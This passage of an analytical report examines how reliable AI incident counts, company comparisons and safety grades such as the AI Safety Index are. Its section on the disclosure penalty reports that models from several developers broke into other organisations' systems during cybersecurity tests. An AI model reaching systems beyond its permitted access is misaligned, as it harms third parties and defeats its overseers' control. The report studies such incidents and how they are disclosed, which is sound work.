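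In 2026, Atherton ran concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in Southeastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. Of the 22 synthetic-media and consumer scams added from February to April, nine took place in Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria, and at least seven of those nine dated from 2023 or 2024. The searches raised the totals for past years and made the database grow faster in 2026 without any new harm.

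Journalists' attention has shifted as well. Chen and colleagues found that robot accidents were a prominent cluster of reports between 2015 and 2018, after which coverage of them fell sharply. Reports on ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports in the OECD monitor into 14 themes and finds similar shifts, with some themes taking a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking one, and others coming and going. A theme's share can shrink because the harm has become rarer or because editors have lost interest in it.

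Media coverage and incident counts can also increase each other. Early in 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the *Guardian* ran a story headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Stories like this may prompt readers to report more scams to the database, and the higher count may lead to more stories. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

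The OECD monitor's incident count seems to have grown mainly because there is more news about AI. OECD (2026), presented at AAAI, reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of all the AI-related events the monitor detects was stable. If 3% of those events involve harm, for example, twice as many events will produce twice as many incidents. The stable share does not show whether AI has become safer or more dangerous per use, because the number of news events is a poor measure of use. If use grew faster than news, harm per use may well have fallen.

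Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where news-based counts can be compared with official ones. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Allowing for a delay of up to six months raised it to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions.

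The mismatch arises partly because the two series cover different events. The database's series seems to include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas supervised by a human driver. The state's figures include many minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. Even so, anyone who followed the news-based count from month to month would have learned almost nothing about the number of collisions.

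Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database's monthly count of self-driving incidents was flat, while the number per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents come from growing use rather than growing risk. But the decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the data do not show that the cars became safer.

The same researchers found an increase in deepfake incidents that neither use nor attention could fully explain. They adjusted 296 incidents for Google searches for "deepfake" and for the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The adjusted figure rose in March 2022 and stayed above its long-run average for the next 43 months.

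However, the popularity of these tools among programmers is a weak measure of exposure, because it does not show how many fakes criminals made or how many people they targeted. Abraham and colleagues describe the result as a pattern in reporting, not a measure of risk per use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* also examined deepfake scams and found the evidence too poor to classify the trend. Attackers do not report how often they try, and failed scams are rarely recorded.

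### Incidents per unit of AI use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure incidents relative to use across the most advanced AI models as a whole, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI risks are insurable.

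One index tracks incidents and the other tracks use, both starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over generative AI, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. The disclosures include banned accounts, content removed and reports of child sexual abuse material. The use index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending has double weight.

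By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the use index 19.26. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen by about 80% from their 2023 level (3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196). Trout and colleagues also compared some of the series in pairs.

| Incidents compared with use | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Incidents per use (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both indices, 2023–2025 | × 3.8 | × 19 | 0.196 |
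| AI Incident Database and business spending, 2023–2025 | about × 2 | × 25 | 0.087 |
| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | about × 3 | × 25 | 0.121 |
| OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | × 5.1 | × 5.8 | 0.875 |

The last row is the only one in which both figures come from the same company, and it shows by far the smallest fall. It covers only one year, but its 12.5% fall is still much smaller than the composite ratio's average fall of more than half per year. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have found more violations because it invested more in looking for them. That is plausible, but the row also shows how much the result depends on the choice of measures.

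They tested this by recalculating the ratio without one or two of the series. It fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. The exception used only the company disclosures, which are largely missing for 2023. With any single series removed, the ratio for 2025 was between 0.11 and 0.31 of its 2023 level, so no one series produces the fall. The test cannot detect a bias that affects several series at once, though, and the authors list many biases:

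- **Media reports.** More attention to AI adds incidents to the AI Incident Database, while growing familiarity means that each failure attracts less coverage. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is by far the stronger effect.
- **Company disclosures.** These rise when a company improves its detection, and they include attempts that the company blocked before anyone came to harm. Each company also changes its criteria over time.
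- **Lawsuits.** Filings depend on lawyers' interest in AI as well as on harm, and most of the cases are American.
- **Use.** Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, process far more text for the same task. Google also runs AI on every search query. Both make use appear to grow faster than it did. User numbers, on the other hand, do not show how much each person uses AI.
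- **Missing data.** There are only three yearly points, and several series have no figures for 2023.

Better detection and blocked attempts inflate the incident index, so correcting for them would make the fall in harm per use larger than 80%. Growing underreporting and the extra text that reasoning models process make the fall look larger than it was. If harm per use had not changed and the use index were accurate, the share of incidents reported would have had to drop to about a fifth of its 2023 level within two years to produce the result. Underreporting seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, but a smaller drop in reporting combined with an inflated use index could explain much of it. Trout and colleagues conclude only that use is growing substantially faster than incidents.

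A lower rate of incidents might not reduce losses if each incident did more damage. If incidents per use fell by 80% and the average loss per incident rose fivefold, the expected loss per use would stay the same. Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing. For 2022 they cite an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, for 2025 a lawsuit over false claims in Google's AI search results that cost a Minnesota solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and for 2026 a growing number of wrongful death suits. These are selected cases, and the largest loss in a year would tend to grow with the number of incidents even if the typical incident stayed the same.

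## Do incident counts show which countries and companies are worst?

Incident counts do not show which countries and companies are worst. A high count can come from more harm, but also from more users, more journalists or more openness, and the databases hold too little information to separate these causes. The counts are a better guide to whose failures the English-language press reports.

### Who leads the lists

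*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) analysed two databases as they stood on 5 May 2024. The AIAAIC repository then held 905 incidents, nearly half of them from the United States. The last column of the table shows each country's count divided by its approximate population.

| Country | AIAAIC incidents | Share of total | Incidents per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
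| United States | 424 | 46.9% | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% | 0.9 |
| China | 53 | 5.9% | 0.04 |
| India | 21 | 2.3% | 0.01 |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% | 0.4 |

The United States has seven times as many recorded incidents as the United Kingdom but only about one and a half times as many per person. Its per-person rate is over 30 times China's, but AI is unlikely to harm Americans 30 times as often. The country label can also refer to either where an incident originated or where it mainly had its effects, so a harm that an American product caused in Kenya could be counted under the United States.

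The AI Incident Database had no country field, so Agarwal and Nene counted incidents by the company that deployed the AI system. Tesla was the deployer in 39 of the 657 incidents, Facebook in 36, Google in 28, Amazon in 21 and OpenAI in 20. The deployer was unknown in 23. Tesla led Facebook by only three incidents, and four named contributors had submitted about half of the database, so one more contributor with an interest in social media could have reversed the order.

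The order looked different by 2026. *Whose Risks Count?*, a November 2026 study, merged AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents since 2016. The researchers could compare 1,901 of these with the reports that companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of those 1,901.

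A ranking of companies based on the 1,901 incidents would omit OpenAI because it is private, even though it had more incidents in the full set than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Among the companies left out of the filings comparison, TikTok, Anthropic and X had the next most incidents.

Rankings also depend on whom researchers hold responsible. In their company-level results, the researchers assigned an incident to the organisation that deployed the AI system, and to the provider only if they could not identify a deployer. If a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model and gives a customer bad advice, the incident counts against the bank. Of the 3,828 incidents that involved malicious use, such as scams and disinformation, 1,706 (45%) had no named provider or deployer. Scammers rarely reveal which voice-cloning tool they used, so its maker is usually not counted, while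 a platform that carried the scam as an advertisement is easy to identify.

### Why one count is higher than another

OpenAI's high count must partly reflect exposure, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users.

Regulators can also raise a company's count by requiring it to report incidents. Cruise, a robotaxi company, had 12 incidents in the 2024 analysis, more than half as many as Amazon. Yet its whole fleet was only 950 vehicles when it recalled their software after an accident in October 2023, according to *Whose Risks Count?*. Robotaxis may well do more harm per vehicle than a shopping site does per customer. But Cruise also had to report collisions under a California rule, and few other AI products face a similar requirement.

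Language affects incident counts through what contributors read. The eight outlets that supplied the most reports to the AI Incident Database were all American or British, led by the *Guardian* with 143. India has a large English-language press but fewer AIAAIC incidents per person than China, which suggests that contributors seldom read Indian newspapers. Atherton's searches in Southeastern Europe found scams that the database had missed.

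Press freedom has a separate effect. Journalists who risk prison for writing about police surveillance will publish fewer stories about facial recognition errors in any language. China's low figure could reflect language, censorship or both. Comparing Japan and Singapore could help to separate the two. Japan has a free press that publishes mostly in Japanese, while Singapore's press publishes largely in English under tighter state control. If language mattered more than press freedom, Singapore would have more recorded incidents than Japan for the same amount of AI use.

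The table lists data that would test each explanation for a high count.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| More users | Use by country and product, in a unit that suits the harm, such as miles driven or conversations |
| More English-language press | Equally thorough searches in local languages |
| A regulator that publishes crash reports | Counts limited to places and products under the same reporting rule |
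| A freer press | Evidence that does not depend on journalists, such as hospital records, fraud complaints and surveys of victims |
| A better-known brand | A sample of harms from court or insurance files, to see what share of each company's cases reached the database |
| More harm per use | Official figures that cover every company, divided by use |

The data in the last row would answer the question most directly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* puts vehicle crash filings, registries of drug side effects and platforms' transparency reports in its highest class of evidence. The researchers could not find such a source for chatbots and self-harm, and they expect the same problem with most AI harms.

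### A worked example

Suppose company A has 50 million users and 40 recorded incidents, and company B has 5 million users and 8 recorded incidents. A's count is five times B's, but A has 0.8 incidents per million users and B has 1.6, so B looks twice as bad by that measure.

This comparison assumes that the database records the same share of each company's harms. The table shows what happens if it records 10% of A's harms and a varying share of B's.

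| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 5 million |
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 8 |
| Recorded incidents per million users | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| **Actual harms per million users if the database records:** | | |
| 10% of A's harms and 10% of B's | 8 | 16 |
| 10% of A's harms and 20% of B's | 8 | 8 |
| 10% of A's harms and 30% of B's | 8 | 5.3 |

If B's reporting probability is 20% instead of 10%, its 8 recorded incidents represent 40 harms instead of 80, and its rate equals A's. At any higher probability, A's rate is worse. Language or a famous name could change reporting by much more than is needed to reverse the ranking.

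Being more open would make B's published figures look worse. If B doubled its reporting probability from 10% to 20%, its recorded incidents would rise from 8 to 16 and its recorded rate from 1.6 to 3.2. B would then look four times as bad as A instead of twice as bad, although it had done no more harm.

Differences between small counts can also arise by chance. If both companies had the same true rate and the same reporting probability, B would still account for 8 or more of the 48 incidents about 7% of the time.

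### The penalty for disclosure

Companies can influence how likely their incidents are to be reported. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will have more recorded incidents than one that caused the same harm and kept quiet. A series of cases in 2026 illustrates this disclosure penalty.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It also encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. By then Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the search, these incidents might never have become public.

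Meta and Google disclosed less readily. Meta confirmed one incident on 5 August, after the technology news site The Information had reported it (Gold 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reported that Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, told the developers in late July. Google disclosed its three incidents to the public only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. Google had made sure that the three companies involved knew. It saw no need for a public statement because they had suffered no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report that cites the *Guardian*.

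In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case to its count. A simple count would put Anthropic first with four, ahead of Google with three and Meta with one. But the companies did not search equally hard. Anthropic's first search had missed the fourth case, and the company then searched 481 million transcripts without finding any more, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular. Anthropic's initial figures imply a rate of about one incident per 47,000 test runs, but comparing that with Meta or Google would require knowing how many runs those companies examined.

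The number of incidents is debatable. Irregular has said that the breaches at its four clients were all part of the same issue, and Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that they were essentially one problem at one supplier. An editor could record one incident for the supplier, four for the developers, or one for each breach, which would give at least seven for Anthropic, Meta and Google alone.

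Disclosure also brought political and legal trouble, which a company avoids for as long as it keeps an incident secret. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic by calling on companies to suspend AI development. OpenAI also reported the breach to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

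Delaying disclosure can also harm a company. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about a breach of a health statistics website, and later apologised for how it had handled the case. Google's delay itself became a news story. One company's openness can also encourage another's, as when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. These cases are too few to show whether companies lose more by publishing or by waiting.

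A reporting rule that covered every developer would reduce the penalty, because rivals would have to report too. Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breaches. California requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but they judge that no case so far has clearly met the state's definition. These reports also do not have to be public, so they might not correct the public databases.

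Investor filings do not fill the gap. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in the filings study (1.7%), and more often warned investors about a general type of risk. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false chatbot answers, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The researchers suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money.

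Tesla had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, while Meta had done so before 41%. This difference doesn't show which company is safer, because companies' warnings have little to do with their own records. When companies began to disclose a type of risk, they had had an incident of that type in the previous year only 6% of the time. Most began after ChatGPT's release, when AI risks became a common topic.

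### Harms that rarely become an event

Some harms would stay out of the databases even if every company were open, because they build up slowly instead of happening on a particular day. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 child-related incidents, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor and the rest from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. The most common type of harm to individual children was sexualisation, often through fake nude images, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use.

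The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking of how common the harms are. Fake nude images of classmates can quickly involve parents, a school and the police, but a chatbot can make a child dependent on it, or slowly persuade the child of something, without ever causing an event that anyone could report. Every incident in the collection also reached the researchers through a third party, such as a journalist or a litigant, and none includes a child's own account.

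One of their examples is a 14-year-old who talked with a Character.AI chatbot for months before he died by suicide in 2024. The researchers note that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message breaking a safety rule. They coded the case as loss of life, so the count of psychological harms leaves out the months before his death. If he had only lost sleep and friends, the case would probably not have been recorded as an incident.

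Incident counts can distort comparisons between companies. An app that students use to make fake nude images could cause a separate incident at every school, while a companion app on which a million teenagers are mildly dependent might cause none. Jiao and colleagues did not record the company or country involved, so their collection cannot be used to measure this distortion. Their coding of the harms was also only moderately reliable (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73).

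For harms this private or diffuse, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. Researchers could ask teenage users of several companion apps the same questions about sleep, friendships and time spent with the chatbot. The researchers would need to follow the same teenagers over time, because teenagers who are already lonely may be more likely to choose a companion app.

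## How reliable are the safety grades given to AI developers?

The best-known safety grades put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of other AI developers, and that finding is fairly reliable. Smaller gaps between companies, and most changes from one edition to the next, are much less reliable. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how closely the reviewers agreed.

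### How the panel arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, test results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then gave each company letter grades by domain. Not every expert graded every domain, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators within a domain.

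The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

| | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | **Score** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | **2.66** |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | **2.28** |
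| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | **2.01** |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | **1.32** |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | **0.88** |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | **0.87** |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | **0.65** |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | **0.47** |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | **0.33** |

Each domain counts for a sixth of the score, even though Existential Safety, which concerns extreme risks from future AI systems, has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each one in Existential Safety would count for 4.2% of the total and each one in Information Sharing for 1.7%.

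Changing the domain weights probably wouldn't change the order of the top three, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. Lower rankings are more fragile. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 even though Alibaba Cloud's letter grades are equal or better in all six domains, a result that only the unrounded domain scores could explain.

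### What confidentiality prevents

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points. Readers cannot judge whether that gap is large because the Institute does not publish how much the reviewers disagreed.

Suppose the reviewers' grades for a company had a standard deviation of 0.7, the distance between a B and a C+. If all seven graded everything, their average would have a standard error of 0.7 / √7 = 0.26. This is roughly how much the average would vary if the Institute picked other panels of seven similar experts. If separate panels of seven had graded Anthropic and OpenAI, the standard error of the gap between the two companies would be √(0.26² + 0.26²) = 0.37, about as large as the gap.

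However, the same experts grade all the companies, which makes the comparison more precise. A strict reviewer marks both companies down, and the strictness cancels out when one grade is subtracted from the other. The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation between reviewers' grades for the two companies. The standard error of the gap is 0.7 × √(2(1 − r) / 7).

| Correlation between a reviewer's two grades | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a gap of 0.38 or more between equally good companies |
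|---|---|---|
| 0 (as with separate panels) | 0.37 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.1% |

The gap between two companies' average grades could be mostly luck or almost certainly real, and the published averages do not show which. Imagine two panels of seven reviewers that both put company A ahead of company B by an average of 0.4 points. On the first panel, every reviewer favours A, by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. On the second, the differences are 2.0, 1.3, 0.6, 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.5. The reviewers there are split three against three with one tie, and A leads only because two of them strongly prefer it.

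Grades for single domains are even less certain. If three reviewers graded a domain, its average would have a standard error of 0.40, which is more than one step on the letter scale.

Reviewers can also reach different grades without disagreeing about any fact, because they choose their own weights. Suppose two reviewers both think a company's whistleblowing policy deserves a B (3.0) and its treatment of whistleblowers an F (0). One puts three-quarters of the weight on the policy and arrives at 2.25. The other puts three-quarters on the treatment and arrives at 0.75.

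The published comments show some disagreement among reviewers. Some found "not much to evaluate" on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation.

Confidentiality may well help reviewers grade more honestly, since academics might hesitate to fail a company that funds their field or hires their students. But the Institute could publish the standard deviation of the grades in each domain, or report whether leaving out any one reviewer changes the ranking, without revealing how each reviewer graded.

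### A scorecard that reports its disagreements

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on every one, for 480 scores in total. Two researchers independently assigned every score. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

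The paper calls 75.6% "substantial agreement", but this figure includes agreement by chance. In the final scores, 53.3% of entries are 1s. If each coder had assigned 1s at random at that rate, they would have agreed 0.533² + 0.467² = 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.51.

This is an estimate, because the coders' first scores may have contained more or fewer 1s than the final ones. But when two coders choose between two options and agree 75.6% of the time, kappa cannot be higher than 0.54, which is below the threshold of about 0.61 for "substantial" agreement on the widely used Landis–Koch scale. Caban argues that this scale has no special authority for AI evaluation, and proposes a minimum of 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha for scoring safety and risk.

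Correcting for chance also makes studies comparable. If two coders in another study each marked 90% of the indicators "yes" at random, they would agree 82% of the time. That is higher than 75.6%, but their kappa would be zero. Papers often omit this correction. Caban found no chance-corrected statistic in 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents.

The kappa of 0.51 measures agreement between the coders' initial scores. The final scores are probably more reliable because several people discussed the hard cases, but a second team would have to repeat the scoring to show how much more. The coders initially disagreed on an average of seven of the 30 indicators per company. In the final ranking, OpenAI met 25 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22, so changing one or two disputed scores could reorder the top four.

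Wang and colleagues published all 480 final scores with their reasons and sources, so readers can check them for errors. For example, the paper lists Palantir among the companies that scored 0% for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but its grid of scores gives Palantir 100%. Palantir's total is also 37% in one place and 47% in another. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice a similar error in the Institute's grades.

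### When experts disagree on principle

Better instructions reduce disagreement that comes from carelessness or vague wording, but some disagreement comes from experts' values. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health, scoring each from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The psychiatrists shared a detailed scoring guide and trained together for 90 minutes beforehand.

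The reliability of a single rater was 0.269, meaning that only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists raised this to 0.525. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of n raters:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r here is the reliability of a single rater. For seven raters, this gives 7 × 0.269 / (1 + 6 × 0.269) = 0.72. Reaching 0.80 would take 11. Grading a company is a different task from grading a chatbot's reply, so these figures only illustrate what a larger panel can achieve.

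The psychiatrists' main disagreement was about whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear, and a larger panel would not have settled it. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 because they wanted the chatbot to say that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not pose as a therapist. This second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Both applied their standards consistently, and an average of 3 would represent neither view.

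The psychiatrists also disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention deficit disorder, so their ratings were least consistent where mistakes could be most dangerous.

The Institute's reviewers may differ in similar ways. One of them argued that interpretability, research into the inner workings of AI models, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". A reviewer who valued that research more would give a higher grade on the same evidence. If the Institute published the spread of grades and the reasons for it, readers could see which grades depend on such a dispute.

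### Missing answers and published policies

Only five of the nine companies completed the Institute's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. These five also have the highest scores, averaging 1.83, while the four that did not respond average 0.58.

This pattern may arise because companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer, or because answering reveals good practices that reviewers would otherwise miss. Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. If the reviewers weighted these indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on this one would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. This is too little to explain the gap between the two groups, but it is seven times the gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

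Google DeepMind and Z.ai completed the survey but skipped the 16 of its 34 questions that concerned whistleblowing. They did so by stating that nothing had changed since the previous year.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from public documents, and companies choose what to publish. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims, must assume official reports are truthful, and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor safety. Wang and colleagues had the same problem because they used only what companies published about themselves. A 0 in their study means they found insufficient public evidence, so a company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose this would score 0. The Foundation Model Transparency Index largely avoids this problem because it is designed to measure disclosure, not safety.

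Relying on documents may put Chinese companies at a particular disadvantage. American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese ones rely more on laws and government standards. The Institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to help with this, but lets them decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying it.

A company may also not follow its own policy, even a good one. The index handles this best for whistleblowing, where it has separate indicators for whether a policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company. For a company with no known whistleblowing cases, reviewers cannot tell whether staff are well treated or too afraid to speak.

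Grades for safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks, depend more on the text of those documents. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- between the last two editions, although the company had withdrawn its promise to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that this retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the five published, which may be why its grade rose.

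The Current Harms domain relies more on behaviour, including test results from outside researchers. But its evidence also stops at 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed from July onwards.

### Comparing editions

The Future of Life Institute highlights changes in rank, such as Meta's rise from sixth to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. The table puts the latest scores beside those in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

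| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

Three things changed between the last two editions:

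- **The panel.** Two of the eight winter reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, left, and Robert Trager joined the remaining six.
- **The indicators.** The Institute kept the 35 winter indicators and added two to Current Harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use.
- **The companies.** Mistral joined the list. It came last, so it did not push any other company down.

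The eight companies in both editions averaged 1.56 in the winter and 1.39 in the summer, and only Meta's score rose. Standards may have slipped, since four of the leading companies weakened their promises to pause. But if the two departing reviewers had graded every company half a point higher than the other six did, their departure alone would have lowered every score by about 0.13, which is most of the average fall. The Institute could check this by recalculating both editions with only the six reviewers who took part in both.

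Ranks and letter grades exaggerate some changes in score. In the winter, the companies in fourth to eighth place were only 0.19 points apart, so Meta's sixth place was nearly a tie for fourth. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 boundary between the two grades. One passage of the summer report still calls that score a C+.

The new indicators do not explain the 0.52-point fall in xAI's score, because its grade in Current Harms was an F both times. Its largest drops were in Governance, from D to F, and Information Sharing, from C to D, which cover whistleblowing and survey participation. For the first time since the first edition, xAI did not return the survey. Some of the drop may therefore come from xAI telling the Institute less rather than from weaker safety. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55 within a year, which also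 looks more like a change in evidence or grading than two opposite changes in how the company works.

A ranking that holds over several editions is better evidence of a real difference than a gap in one edition. In July 2025 the Institute issued a press release titled *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). The gap was 0.34 points, which could have been chance. OpenAI has stayed ahead in both editions since, which makes chance less likely, although largely the same reviewers graded the last two.

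### Why the Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profits over safety. By making safety practices visible and easy to compare, it hopes to create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. As evidence that companies care, he pointed out that more than half now take part, after little interest at first. Taking part shows that a company cares about its grade, but the company could improve its answers without improving its safeguards.

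The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for AI regulation, and it chooses the indicators and the reviewers. Axios noted that several panellists share the Institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. On the Institute's page for the index, the panellist David Krueger calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Reviewers with similar views may agree closely and still all be too harsh, or all overlook the same problem. Such shared errors would probably affect how high the grades are more than the order of the companies. For example, the panel's idea of adequate safety matters more to whether Anthropic deserves a C+ or a B+ than to its lead over Meta.

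Mistral objects to the index's concept of safety. It told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models openly, because businesses using those models can add the safety controls they need. The Institute contrasts Mistral's last place with Europe's lead in AI regulation, but one company's grade is weak evidence about the effect of a law.

The grade also depends partly on a company's support for regulation. An A in Information Sharing requires a company to advocate stronger safety standards in public and to legislators, and a company whose messaging undermines safety regulation gets an F. Another indicator in that domain is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company with excellent safeguards could therefore lose marks for lobbying against a safety bill. Readers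 who think lobbying has no place in a safety grade can leave out this domain without changing the order of the top three.

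## Did AI developers become less transparent between 2024 and 2025?

Several AI developers clearly disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, but the fall in the average transparency score is a poor measure of the decline. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. About two-thirds of the latest fall is because the researchers scored a different set of companies. The rest reflects both changes in the companies' behaviour and a change in the test.

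### Three editions of one index

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about each developer's main model, and a developer earns a point for each adequate public disclosure. "Upstream" indicators cover what goes into building the model, such as data, labour and computing power. "Model" indicators cover its properties and risks, and "downstream" indicators cover its distribution and use.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
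|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Reports written by the companies | 0 | 14 | 7 |
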